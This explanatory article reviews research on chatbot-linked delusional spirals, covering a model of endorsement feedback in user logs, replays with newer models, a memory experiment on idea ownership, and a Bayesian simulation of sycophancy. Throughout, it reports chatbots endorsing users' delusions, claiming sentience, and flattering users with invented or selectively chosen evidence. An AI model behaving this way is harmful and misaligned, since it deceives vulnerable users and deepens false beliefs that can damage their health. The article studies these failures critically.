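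The rival hypothesis is that the chatbot only echoes what the user already believes. People have also built delusions around television newsreaders, and nobody concludes that the newsreader caused the illness. On this view, a chatbot differs only in that it answers. Its agreement looks sinister in a transcript but changes nothing, because the user would have continued in the same direction whatever it wrote. Psychiatrists have long known that contradicting a patient's delusion seldom cures it, which makes this view more plausible. Mehta and colleagues cite the case report on Ms. A in support of it, although her doctors thought that ChatGPT had clearly helped her first delusion to form.

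Both hypotheses predict logs full of agreement. They differ on whether a chatbot's endorsement of a delusion makes the user more likely to endorse one afterwards than the user's own earlier messages would suggest.

### Four pathways

Mehta and colleagues reduced each message to a single fact: whether it endorses a delusion. They then allowed for four kinds of influence.

- In *mirroring*, the user's endorsements make later endorsements by the chatbot more likely.
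- In *reinforcement*, the chatbot's endorsements make later endorsements by the user more likely.
- In *entrenchment*, the user's endorsements make the user's own later ones more likely.
- In *self-consistency*, the chatbot's endorsements make its own later ones more likely.

The model works in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For each new message, the model gives:

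log-odds of endorsement = baseline + β(other) × z(other) + β(self) × z(self)

Here z is a running total of past endorsements along one pathway, and β is the strength of that pathway. The total fades over time:

z(now) = e^(−λ) × [z(previous turn) + new endorsements]

The decay rate λ sets how quickly an endorsement loses its effect. Decay is counted in turns of the party being influenced, so mirroring fades with each chatbot message and reinforcement fades with each user message. If a user sends two delusional messages before the chatbot answers, both count. All totals reset to zero when a new conversation begins. Baselines and strengths can differ between participants, but each pathway has the same decay rate for everyone.

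The echo hypothesis removes reinforcement from this model but keeps the user's influence on the chatbot and each party's influence on itself. Mehta and colleagues fitted both versions to 390,447 messages and used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether adding reinforcement improved the predictions by more than chance would. In the paper's April 2026 version, the test statistic was about 3,008 for three extra parameters. Anything above roughly 8 would have been significant at the usual 5% level.

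So the echo model fits these logs worse, and chance is not a credible explanation. But with this many messages, even a weak link would be highly statistically significant. Including the chatbot's endorsements improved the log-likelihood by about 0.008 units per user message, which means it raised the probability that the model gave to what the user actually did by a little under 1% on average. The estimated strengths give a better idea of how much the pathway matters.

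### A worked example

Mehta and colleagues revised the paper in October 2026 and refitted the model with a more exact method. They calculated the fit at 125 points per person, whereas in the April version they had approximated the differences between participants with a bell curve around each person's best fit. In the table below, the mirroring and reinforcement rows use the October estimates, and the other two use the April ones. The last two columns follow from the formula.

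| Pathway | Strength (β) | Decay rate (λ) | Half-life in turns | Effect on the next message | Total effect on all later messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot (mirroring) | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Chatbot to user (reinforcement) | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| User to user (entrenchment) | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.4 | 0.76 | 3.0 |
| Chatbot to chatbot (self-consistency) | 1.24 | 0.27 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 4.0 |

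An endorsement's strength decays once before it first has an effect, so by the chatbot's next reply it has fallen from 5.68 to 5.68 × e^(−1.51), or about 1.25. No message has the full effect of 5.68, which would multiply the odds by almost 300.

Suppose a user endorses a delusion for the first time in a conversation. If the chatbot would otherwise have had a 7% chance of endorsing one, which is close to the estimated baseline, adding 1.25 to the log-odds raises that chance to 21%. If the chatbot does endorse it, the user's next message also becomes more likely to endorse a delusion. The baseline chance is about 5%. The user's own earlier message raises it to 10%, and the chatbot's reply raises it to 16%.

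That last step, from 10% to 16%, distinguishes the two hypotheses. If the chatbot were only echoing the user, the figure would have stayed at 10%.

The two cross-influences then fade at different speeds. The next table follows one endorsement by each party, measured in log-odds.

| Turn of the party under influence | User's effect on the chatbot | Chatbot's effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.25 | 0.53 |
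| Second | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Third | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The curves cross after about 2.3 turns, so from the third turn onwards the chatbot's message has the larger remaining effect. Mehta and colleagues describe users' influence as strong but short-lived and chatbots' influence as longer-lasting. That is correct, but both influences are very small by the time the chatbot's is larger. An effect of 0.09 would move a 10% chance to about 11%. The longer duration of the chatbot's influence matters mainly when the chatbot endorses the delusion again before the effect of its last endorsement has faded.

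The user-to-chatbot strength is also much less certain than the others. In April the estimate was 2.57, less than half the October figure, while the chatbot-to-user strength hardly changed (1.27, then 1.25). The April paper reported that all four pathways were significant, but its table gives this one a 95% confidence interval of −3.16 to 8.31, which includes zero. Participants also differed far more on this pathway than on any other, and with only 19 participants, a few unusual people can shift the average a lot.

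This uncertainty affects which party appears to have more influence. With the October figures, a user's endorsement has a larger total effect on the chatbot (1.6) than the chatbot's has on the user (0.9). With the April figures, the user's effect is slightly smaller than the chatbot's (0.8 against 0.9). The logs are therefore better evidence that users and chatbots influence each other than that either has more influence.

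### Why the chatbot's influence on itself dominates

Mehta and colleagues calculated how much influence each pathway had at every message in the logs. The strongest on average was self-consistency, the chatbot's effect on its own later messages, at 1.09 log-odds. The other three pathways averaged between 0.24 and 0.39. In the April analysis, the chatbot's earlier endorsements multiplied the odds that it would endorse again by at least 7.4 during about a quarter of all messages. The user's earlier endorsements had that much effect on the user during less than 3% of messages.

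Part of the explanation is that the effects of self-endorsements accumulate. Each one takes two and a half turns to lose half its effect, so the next usually arrives while the previous one still has influence. A single endorsement raises the chance of another in the chatbot's next reply from the 7% baseline to 16%. The chance is 41% after three in a row and 59% after five, even if the user has contributed nothing. Mirroring can't build up like this because less than a quarter of its effect remains after each turn.

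But the user's influence on themselves starts almost as strong and fades almost as slowly, so accumulation doesn't explain why the chatbot's average is nearly three times as high. The main reason is that the chatbots endorsed delusions more often, in 28.6% of their messages compared with 15.3% of the users'. Multiplying each rate by the total effect of one endorsement gives 0.286 × 4.0 = 1.1 for the chatbots and 0.153 × 3.0 = 0.5 for the users, close to the averages that Mehta and colleagues report. The effects of the chatbots' endorsements lasted somewhat longer, and there were more than twice as many of them. The chatbots' messages were also longer, so some of their greater influence may reflect how much they wrote.

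Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that the user sets spinning and that then keeps the delusion going. Their proposed mechanism is plausible because training rewards a model for predicting text that fits its context, including its own earlier replies, and a sudden self-contradiction usually doesn't fit. Consistency is normally desirable in a chatbot, and other researchers are working to increase it.

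Most safety tests check how a chatbot responds to a delusional user. If the flywheel account is right, developers should also test whether the chatbot can recover after endorsing the delusion. Mehta and colleagues recommend this because, with billions of messages a week, some bad replies are certain to get through. Occasional corrections by the user might not be enough, since the chatbot's earlier replies would still be in the context. Brooks's first fifty or so reality checks fit this account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that ChatGPT was telling him what he hoped to hear.

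### Does prediction show influence?

Randomly assigning people to chatbots that encourage or resist delusions would be the clean way to test influence, but it would be plainly unethical. Mehta and colleagues instead used Granger causality, a concept from economics. One series of events Granger-causes another if adding its past to the other's past improves predictions of the other's future. Despite the name, this doesn't show that the first series causes the second. A falling barometer helps to predict rain, even after accounting for yesterday's rain, but it doesn't cause the rain. Mehta and colleagues state that hidden common causes could produce their results.

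The subject of the conversation is an obvious possible confounder. The statistical model gives each participant one baseline, although the same person may ask for a recipe in one chat and discuss cosmic awakening in the next. Suppose a participant has ten conversations of equal length. In seven, the chatbot never endorses a delusion. In the other three, it does so in 90% of its messages, independently each time. Overall, it endorses a delusion in 27% of its messages, close to the real figure. But after any endorsing message, the chance that the next one also endorses a delusion is 90%, because both come from one of those three conversations. A model with a single baseline per person would estimate strong self-influence, even though no message had affected any other.

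Real conversations are less simple than that, and earlier replies in a context certainly affect later ones. But some of the measured self-consistency must come from differences between conversations, and the published estimates don't show how much. A baseline for each conversation would help separate these differences from the influence of earlier replies.

Users' prompts can have the same effect within a conversation. If a user asks for a ten-chapter manifesto and then types "continue" nine times, the chatbot may endorse a delusion in ten replies in a row while the user's nine short messages count as neutral. In the model, the chatbot's earlier replies would appear to drive its later ones, even though the user requested every chapter.

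The chatbot-to-user link could also come from a hidden common cause, most likely the user's existing beliefs. People often hint at a belief before they state it. Suppose someone who privately thinks their chatbot is alive asks whether it was different before they met. The question doesn't endorse the belief, so it doesn't count as a delusional message. The chatbot responds that the user woke it, which does count. The user then writes that they knew it all along. In the data, the chatbot endorsed the belief first and the user followed, which the model treats as reinforcement. But the user held the belief from the start, and the chatbot's reply helped predict their next message only because it was a response to the hint.

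Better labels for users would reduce this problem. The language model's labels matched the human majority less well for users' delusions than for chatbots', and the human raters also agreed less with each other about users' delusions. When the labels record a user's beliefs incompletely, the chatbot's replies provide further information about those beliefs, so some of what looks like the chatbot's influence may be the user continuing to believe the same thing.

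Random labelling mistakes usually make a link look weaker than it is, but these mistakes may not be random. The labelling model is given the three preceding messages, which normally include the other party's latest one. If a user writes "exactly, that's what I mean", the model is more likely to label it delusional after an extravagant reply than after a sober one. This is sensible, because the words mean something different in each case, but it also makes one party's labels depend on the other's recent messages. That dependence is short-range, as are the cross-influences that Mehta and colleagues measured, which last only two or three turns. Relabelling a sample with the other party's messages hidden would show whether the dependence affects the results.

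Most of the 19 participants joined because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, so the sample probably over-represents people who are easily influenced by chatbots. The estimates therefore describe conversations that went badly, mostly with one model. They don't measure how often conversations go badly, or whether the chatbot-to-user pathway is as strong in people who weren't harmed.

A half-life of 0.81 turns describes how quickly a chatbot's message stops affecting whether the user's next messages endorse a delusion, not how quickly the user's belief fades. The model also resets every total when a new chat begins, so a user who ends one chat convinced of a delusion starts the next with no recorded history. It therefore can't measure influence that lasts for days, which is the kind that worries clinicians.

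### Endorsement is not first mention

None of these estimates identifies who introduced an idea, because the model records that a message endorsed a delusion but not which one. If a user writes that they can see the future and the chatbot replies that it has a soul, the data contain two endorsements in a row, and the model can count this as mirroring even though the chatbot brought up a new subject.

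The usual description of a spiral assumes that the user introduces the idea. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) reports that the researchers see a pattern in which a person presents an unusual idea and the model affirms it, sometimes helping to build a delusional world around it. Mehta and colleagues likewise begin their account of the feedback loop with a proposition from a vulnerable user. That may well be the usual order, but neither paper measured it, and the short summaries of the 19 logs include at least one exception. One participant came to believe that they had invented a way to see into the future after the chatbot gave them an erroneous explanation of physics. In another log, the user asked for mind-blowing insights about reality and the chatbot supplied a framework, "Stillness Wave Theory", which they then developed together.

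A study of where ideas originated would have to trace each one from the first message that mentions it to the message that treats it as true. The 28 codes could help find the relevant passages, but someone would still have to read backwards from "Stillness Wave Theory" to see whether the user introduced the idea of stillness.

### The same history with a different model

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a later study by many of the same researchers, partly tests causation. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, each up to about 20 messages long, from 18 participants. At every user message, they gave another model the exact transcript up to that point and had it write the next reply. An automated judge scored the reply, then the researchers discarded it and continued with the original transcript. Every model received the same history, so systematic differences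 between the replies must come from the models.

In the original transcripts, the chatbots showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, at a rate of 86.2%. Given the same histories, the rate was 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15.6% for GPT-5.4, even though the histories were full of delusional replies presented as the new model's own. So a chatbot's past replies don't force it to continue in the same way, and the flywheel may be a property of GPT-4o and similar models more than of chatbots in general. The comparison somewhat favours the newer models, because the researchers chose these passages for the original chatbot's bad behaviour.

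Moore and colleagues also varied how much earlier conversation GPT-5.4 received before each passage. Every additional 100 messages raised its rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after they controlled for how often the chatbot had behaved that way before. Its sycophancy showed no clear change. This experiment gives better evidence about cause than the logs alone, because the researchers changed the context themselves. The increase suggests that a long history has an effect beyond the chatbot's tendency to match its own earlier endorsements, and the rest of that history consists of the user's messages.

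When the researchers gave the histories back to GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original conversations, its rate was only 50.3%. Part of the drop is expected because the researchers had chosen the worst passages, and replies vary by chance, so a rerun is unlikely to be as bad every time. Moore and colleagues suggest that the original chatbots may also have had material missing from the logs, such as hidden instructions or memories from other chats. If so, some of what the four-pathway model attributes to a chatbot's own earlier replies may have come from things the user had told it weeks before.

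## An experiment on remembering who had the idea

A user who told a chatbot something weeks ago may have forgotten it by the time the chatbot brings it up. Even a user who remembers an idea well may be wrong about whose it was. Psychologists call memory for the idea itself item memory and memory for where it came from source memory. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues tested how well people remember the source of ideas they worked on with a chatbot in *The AI Memory Gap* (2026).

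### How people work out where a memory came from

The usual explanation of source memory is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) described in *Source Monitoring*. It holds that people infer where a memory came from based on what the memory is like, because memories don't carry labels naming their source. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers how a news story sounded but remembers no pictures will probably conclude that it came from the radio. Memories of things people saw or heard tend to include more sensory detail, while memories of things they thought up tend to include more traces of mental effort. People also judge by plausibility. *Source memory for advertisements* points out that they may decide they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it sounds left-wing, even if they don't remember the newspaper.

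These inferences often work, but they become less accurate when two sources are very similar, according to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*. In a chat, both parties write about the same subject in the same window, and the chatbot often repeats the user's idea. The effort cue may fail too, since a user who asks a leading question in passing has barely thought about it. Chatbots also write very fluently, and people may mistake fluency, the ease with which they take something in, for a sign that they produced the material themselves.

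Perfect and Stark, in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, report that people who improve another person's idea later claim it as their own far more often than people who imagine it or hear it again. According to a summary in *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*, Stark and colleagues found in 2007 that this happened even when they asked people directly whose idea it was. One explanation is that improving an idea involves much the same thinking as having one.

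### Forty ideas and a week's delay

Zindulka and colleagues recruited 184 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States, about three-quarters of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean, and entered five ideas for each, in one to three keywords. For half of the problems, they had to think of the ideas themselves, and the software blocked pasting. For the other half, they used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini and had to copy its words, because the form let them delete text but not type it.

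They then wrote one sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot, so every participant had some ideas in each of the four combinations.

About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. They didn't see the keywords. For each sentence they remembered working on, they chose whether they had come up with the underlying idea "on my own" or "with AI support". They answered the same question about the sentence itself and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study was about memory.

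| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Average confidence about the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

Guessing would give the right answer half the time, so 37.7% is worse than chance. Forgetting alone can't explain that. Something must have led people towards the wrong answer, most likely the sentence in front of them.

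This is easier to see if we convert the results into how often people called an idea their own. When they had written the sentence, they claimed 92% of their own ideas and 62% of the chatbot's. When the chatbot had written the sentence, they claimed 64% of their own ideas and 21% of the chatbot's. On average, the rate was 37 percentage points higher when the idea was theirs and 35 points higher when they had written the sentence, so who wrote the sentence influenced people's answers about as much as who had the idea.

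The test encouraged this somewhat, because the sentence was the best clue on the screen. In a questionnaire afterwards, 58% of participants mentioned writing style as a clue. Zindulka and colleagues argue that real memory was also involved, because participants were right about 80–90% of the time, while people trying to spot AI-generated text are usually right only 50–55% of the time. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because recognising one's own writing is easier than judging a stranger's. Outside the test, people who half remember a chat probably rely on style too, so the test may resemble everyday remembering in this respect.

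### Two opposite errors

When the participant had the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence, participants credited the chatbot with a part in the idea 36% of the time. This is the closest the experiment comes to a user who types a short idea, has the chatbot turn it into a polished paragraph, and later remembers the paragraph as the chatbot's revelation. The chatbots in the 19 people's logs often rephrased users' ideas, so this could have happened many times in one conversation. Wegner's students credited a partner with answers they themselves were producing at that moment, whereas these participants were looking back after a week.

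The opposite error was more common. When the chatbot supplied the idea and participants wrote the sentence, they claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time, much as people do after improving someone else's idea. This might explain why some users with spiral personas were upset to find "their" ideas in strangers' posts and suspected theft. If a model gave many people the same imagery and each wrote about it in their own words, they could all sincerely remember inventing it. Nobody has tested whether that happened.

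Either error can lead a user to count one opinion twice, because the chatbot's agreement then looks independent.

### Confidence and guessing

At the end of the test, participants estimated how many sources they had identified correctly. On average, their estimates were 12% higher than their actual scores for ideas and 6% higher for sentences. These are relative figures, so someone who scored 50% on ideas would typically have guessed about 56%.

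Participants were much more overconfident about ideas that came from the chatbot and that they had then written up themselves. Their confidence on these ideas averaged 80 out of 100, although they were right only 38% of the time, and they were no more confident when right than when wrong. For ideas they had thought of and written up alone, their confidence was about 11 points higher when they were right. A user's certainty about who had an idea is therefore least informative when one party had the idea and the other put it into words.

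Some correct answers are lucky guesses, so Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a multinomial processing tree, a model that splits each answer into steps. First, the person either recognises the item or doesn't. If they recognise it, they remember its source with probability s. Otherwise they guess, and β is the probability that they guess "with AI support". For a recognised item that did come from the chatbot:

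probability of a correct answer = s + (1 − s) × β

| Estimate | Ideas | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the item | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Remembers the source (s) | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Guesses "with AI support" (β) | 0.43 | 0.60 |

For ideas from the chatbot, this gives 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43, or about 65%. Participants remembered the source of about two in five of the ideas they recognised, and roughly 40% of their correct answers about the chatbot's ideas were guesses. When they guessed, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the chatbot with sentences. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that a bare idea feels like one's own thought, while a fluent sentence seems more like a chatbot's work.

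The model can't account for the 37.7%, however. It assumes that a person guesses the same way about every idea, so even someone with no source memory would correctly attribute 43% of the chatbot's ideas. The researchers acknowledge that the model doesn't capture some of the dependence between answers. Most likely, people who had forgotten the source of an idea based their answer on who seemed to have written the sentence.

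On these everyday problems, participants took credit for the chatbot's ideas more often than they credited the chatbot with their own. This bias towards oneself makes it harder to argue that people generally give chatbots too much credit for ideas. The experiment shows that a chatbot's wording can make people doubt that an idea was theirs, but it gives stronger evidence that people mistake the chatbot's ideas for their own.

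### How far the result applies to a long conversation

The researchers chose problems that were unlikely to provoke strong feelings, and participants got through 40 ideas in a little over an hour. Someone who believes they have awakened a machine may think about it for weeks. They might remember who said what more accurately because it matters to them, or less accurately because they have retold the story often. Their belief could also bias their memory. If people fill gaps in memory with whatever source seems plausible, a user who is sure that a hidden being contacted them will tend to remember that the being spoke first.

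Another problem is that the answer option "With AI support" covers both ideas that came from the chatbot alone and ideas that the participant and chatbot developed together. The researchers also counted every idea from the chatbot half of the task as AI-supported. Suppose a participant asked the chatbot whether floating barriers would work, then pasted "floating barriers" from its reply. If they said a week later that the idea was theirs, that answer counted as an error, even though they had thought of it first. A participant whose keywords the chatbot had turned into a full proposal could also reasonably feel that the idea had AI support. Some of the recorded errors may therefore be disagreements about what counts as having an idea.

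Asking the chatbot who had an idea wouldn't settle the question. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open models on word pairs. Either the researchers or the model supplied the second word of each pair, and the model then had to identify which. When asked immediately, the models recognised their own words every time. When asked after a block of 10 or 20 pairs, without feedback on their answers, they correctly identified the source of 38% of their own words and 76% of the researchers'. They tended to credit the other party, even though the whole exchange was still in their context. The figures may not apply to current chatbots, because the models were Gemma and Llama systems well behind today's best, and single words are much less distinctive than a theory of the universe. But a chatbot with this bias would often credit users with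 its own ideas.

### Tools that keep a record

If software records where text came from, writers don't have to remember. *The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) presents HaLLMark, a text editor with GPT-4 built in. The editor stores every prompt and reply on a timeline and colours text orange when the writer pastes it from a reply. If the writer rewrites a passage, the orange disappears and the software counts the new words as the writer's. The writer can mark such text green, for "AI-influenced", but only by hand, because the researchers tried automatic methods and found them too unreliable.

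Thirteen creative writers spent 20 minutes on a story with HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another with an ordinary chat interface.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | HaLLMark |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with publishing the story under their own name (1–7) | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Helpfulness for telling others how they had used AI (1–7) | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Share of the story in the AI's exact words | 13.7% | 3.5% |

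The writers clearly liked the record, but Hoque and colleagues didn't test whether it improved their memory. The drop in the AI's exact words is also ambiguous. One writer said the colouring encouraged them to modify the AI's text, and on average the writers marked only 3% of their stories as AI-influenced. If they were putting the AI's ideas into their own words, they were doing what led Zindulka's participants to misremember most, while the record showed less and less AI involvement.

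*Souffleur* (Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist, 2026) describes a phone display for spoken conversations with a chatbot. The display colours both wording and whole topics, using orange for the person and blue for the chatbot. A topic takes one party's colour if that party said at least 65% of the words on it, and both colours otherwise. In a study with 48 people, those who used the display recalled 22% of the conversation's main points, compared with 27% for those who saw an ordinary transcript. The difference was not reliable, and the study was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The study tested what people remembered of the conversation, not whether they remembered who had said it.

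The 65% rule would work badly for a delusional spiral. Souffleur would have coloured most of Allan Brooks's topics blue, including any he had started, because ChatGPT wrote so much more than he did. In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people who had used an AI tool to write supportive replies to strangers online. Their sense of ownership depended partly on how much the AI had written, but also on whether the intention behind the reply was theirs and whether they had the final say over how to express it, neither of which a word count measures.

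In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems for tasks such as writing, coding and design. The user and the system often shaped the goal together, but the systems seldom recorded who contributed which parts. One exception, the design tool CoExploreDS, marks the source of each part. Ram and colleagues warn of "induced" intents, which a system suggests and the user later believes were their own. They reviewed published prototypes rather than everyday chatbots, but chatbots can easily induce intents too. Suppose a chatbot offers to explain the theory's implications for encryption, for banking or for space travel, and the user replies, "Encryption, please." The log contains a request from the user, who might never have thought of encryption without the menu.

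### Why a record of wording doesn't settle who had the idea

Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nobody Did This* that when people think by talking to a chatbot, they may never establish which ideas are theirs, which leaves nothing for a log to record. For a workshop on the problem, they planned an exercise in which groups would receive a finished report, its drafts and a full log of the AI's involvement, then try to work out who had the original idea for the report's central framing. The organisers expected the groups to fail. Because they were also writing the materials, a failure would illustrate their argument but not test it.

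The argument is too pessimistic about chat logs in one respect. A complete log shows who first mentioned a word or claim, which would correct many of the errors that Zindulka and colleagues found. For example, a user who is sure that the chatbot brought up recursion might search for the word and find it in their own second message.

But whoever uses a word first didn't always have the idea first. A chatbot might describe a thought that keeps turning back on itself, and the user might ask whether it means recursion. A search for "recursion" would find it first in the user's message, even though the chatbot had already described the idea. The user might also have read about recursion that morning, or suspected for years that minds work this way without ever typing it.

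Zindulka and colleagues suggest recording where an idea came from when it arises, rather than trying to remember later. For a chatbot user, a short dated note written before the conversation would record what they already believed, which the log leaves out. It wouldn't show how much a reply depended on the way they asked, which they could test only by rerunning the conversation.

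## A formal model: how an echo is mistaken for evidence

A user who forgets that an idea was theirs may take the chatbot's agreement for a second opinion. Someone with a perfect memory can make a similar mistake if they don't realise how much the chatbot's replies depend on what they have said. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Kartik Chandra and three colleagues worked out how much damage this could do. The user in their model forgets nothing, doesn't want flattery, and revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

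### One round of conversation

The user wants to settle a single yes-or-no question. In Chandra and colleagues' example, she wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and the truth is that they are safe. She starts at 50–50, and each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
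2. The chatbot privately gathers two pieces of evidence, such as a study of autism and a news story about a child's reaction to a flu shot.
3. The chatbot reports one of them, truthfully or not.
4. The user updates her belief using Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Each piece of evidence has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one.

An impartial reply truthfully reports one of the two pieces, chosen at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever would most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up. The chatbot has no view about vaccines and no plan to convince anyone. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues take 50–70% as a rough range for 2025 models.

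A catastrophic delusional spiral occurs when the user becomes at least 99% confident in the false answer within 100 rounds. At that level of confidence, she might act on the belief by cancelling a vaccination.

### Twelve reports from certainty

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. When the user hears a report of danger, she multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by

(chance of this report if they are dangerous) ÷ (chance of this report if they are safe) = (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5

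A report of safety divides the odds by 1.5. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so 40 reports of danger and 28 of safety have the same effect as 12 of danger and none of safety. If she starts from even odds, 11 more reports of danger than of safety take her to about 86 to 1, or 98.9%, and 12 more take her to about 130 to 1, which is above 99%.

The factor of 1.5 is correct only if the chatbot is impartial. Once the user has said that vaccines are dangerous, a sycophantic chatbot will report danger whether or not vaccines are dangerous. Because the report is equally likely in both cases, the correct factor is 1, and her odds should not change. If she multiplies by 1.5 anyway, she is counting the opinion she last gave as evidence for itself.

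The mistake then reinforces itself. One confirming report raises her confidence from 50% to 60%, which makes her more likely to state the same opinion again and get another confirming report. If every reply is sycophantic, she ends up certain of the opinion she happened to state first about 74% of the time, even though in this model that first choice is little more than a coin toss. Once either side leads by two reports, she is only 69% confident in it but has a 90% chance of ending up certain of it.

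### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues first simulated a naive user, who assumes the chatbot is impartial. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π. With an impartial chatbot, fewer than 1% ended in a catastrophic spiral, because real evidence occasionally points the wrong way many times in a row. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and it reached one half at π = 1. The other half of users at π = 1 became just as certain of the truth, but their certainty was equally unjustified.

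Between these extremes there is a tipping point, which at π = 0.5 is 60% confidence in the false answer. A user below 60% tends to drift back towards the truth, but above it the average reply makes her more confident in the false answer. A single confirming report is enough to bring her to 60%. Under the model's rules, the spiral rate at this setting is roughly 30%.

Mistakes alone would also mislead some users, so the researchers built a second chatbot that makes random errors as often as the first one flatters. It causes fewer spirals at every value of π above zero. If all its replies are random, about 23% of users pass the 99% mark within 100 rounds, compared with 50% for the chatbot that always flatters. Random errors partly cancel out, whereas flattering ones follow the user's opinion and strengthen it.

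### A chatbot that never lies

The researchers then limited the sycophantic chatbot to true statements, to model chatbots that look up and cite sources. It could still choose which of its two pieces of evidence to report. The table gives the chance that a reply supports the opinion the user has just stated.

| Stated opinion | Impartial reply | Sycophantic reply, true statements only | Sycophantic reply, free to invent |
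|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" (false) | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| "Safe" (true) | 60% | 84% | 100% |

The figure is 64% because the chatbot has two pieces to choose from. Both point towards safety only 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5). Otherwise, at least one is alarming, and the chatbot can report it truthfully.

With this limit, at most about 15% of users spiral even if the chatbot always picks the most flattering truth, compared with half when it can make things up. The naive user still misreads the replies. She multiplies her odds by 1.5 when the chatbot agrees with her, although the correct factor is only about 1.3. When it disagrees, she again uses 1.5, although the correct factor is 2.25, because a sycophantic chatbot disagrees only if both pieces of evidence are against her. Checking the chatbot's citations wouldn't help, because they are all genuine and she would need to know what it had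 left out.

### A user who expects flattery

In another set of simulations, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She starts by treating every value of that rate, π, as equally likely, then uses the replies to estimate both π and whether vaccines are safe. These informed users spiral much less often than naive ones. The chart of their spiral rates only goes up to 0.015, compared with 0.6 for naive users, according to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*.

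Suppose the chatbot agrees twelve times in a row that vaccines are dangerous. The naive user becomes more than 99% confident that they are, but the informed user reaches only 60%, because flattery explains the agreement almost as well as real danger does.

She can still go wrong when the chatbot contradicts her. A chatbot that is free to invent evidence never contradicts her when it is being sycophantic, so she knows that any contradiction is honest. But honest evidence supports the wrong conclusion two times in five. If she says that vaccines are safe and gets a truthful but unrepresentative report of danger, she gives it full weight. She also concludes that the chatbot is less sycophantic than she had feared, so she gives more weight to its next few flattering replies. This fits the simulations, in which spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between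 0.1 and 0.5, then declined from 0.6 as the flattery became easier to spot.

Some error is unavoidable even for a user who correctly understands how the chatbot works. If she starts at even odds, she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most one in 99 conversations, averaged over the sycophancy rates she thought possible. This limit follows from Bayes' rule and holds for any strategy the chatbot uses. The informed user's remaining spirals therefore happen about as often as the errors anyone would make by acting on 99% confidence. Chandra and colleagues respond that even a small rate matters when there are so many users, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people."

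Oddly, combining the two remedies worked less well than informing users alone. Informed users spiraled more often with the chatbot limited to true statements than with the one that could make things up. The researchers suspect that selective truth is harder to detect. Another likely reason is that the truthful chatbot's replies still contain some information, so the user is right to keep listening, whereas she soon ignores a blatant flatterer and remains undecided.

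The "ideal Bayesians" who do badly are mainly the naive ones, who calculate perfectly but are wrong about where the reports come from. Real people who suspect flattery may not discount it as well as the model's informed user does. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots but kept spiralling, and PPC Land notes that some people who recognise flattery accept it as valid or even welcome it.

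### A number puzzle with a flattering assistant

Batista and Griffiths (2026) make a similar argument in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* and test it on people. They adapted a puzzle from 1960 in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In their version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. People tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two.

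Suppose a participant makes that guess and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. If the numbers go no higher than 20, only 8 sequences fit the narrow rule, while 1,000 fit the true one (counting repeats and any order). A participant who thinks the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that fit the hidden rule should therefore treat 8-10-12 as strong evidence for the guess, because it is 125 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the true one. But if the chatbot chose the example to fit the guess, it was equally likely under either rule and is evidence for neither.

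Batista and Griffiths prove that one such echoed example leaves the overall spread of beliefs unchanged when averaged over many rational users, but makes each user more confident in the guess they started with.

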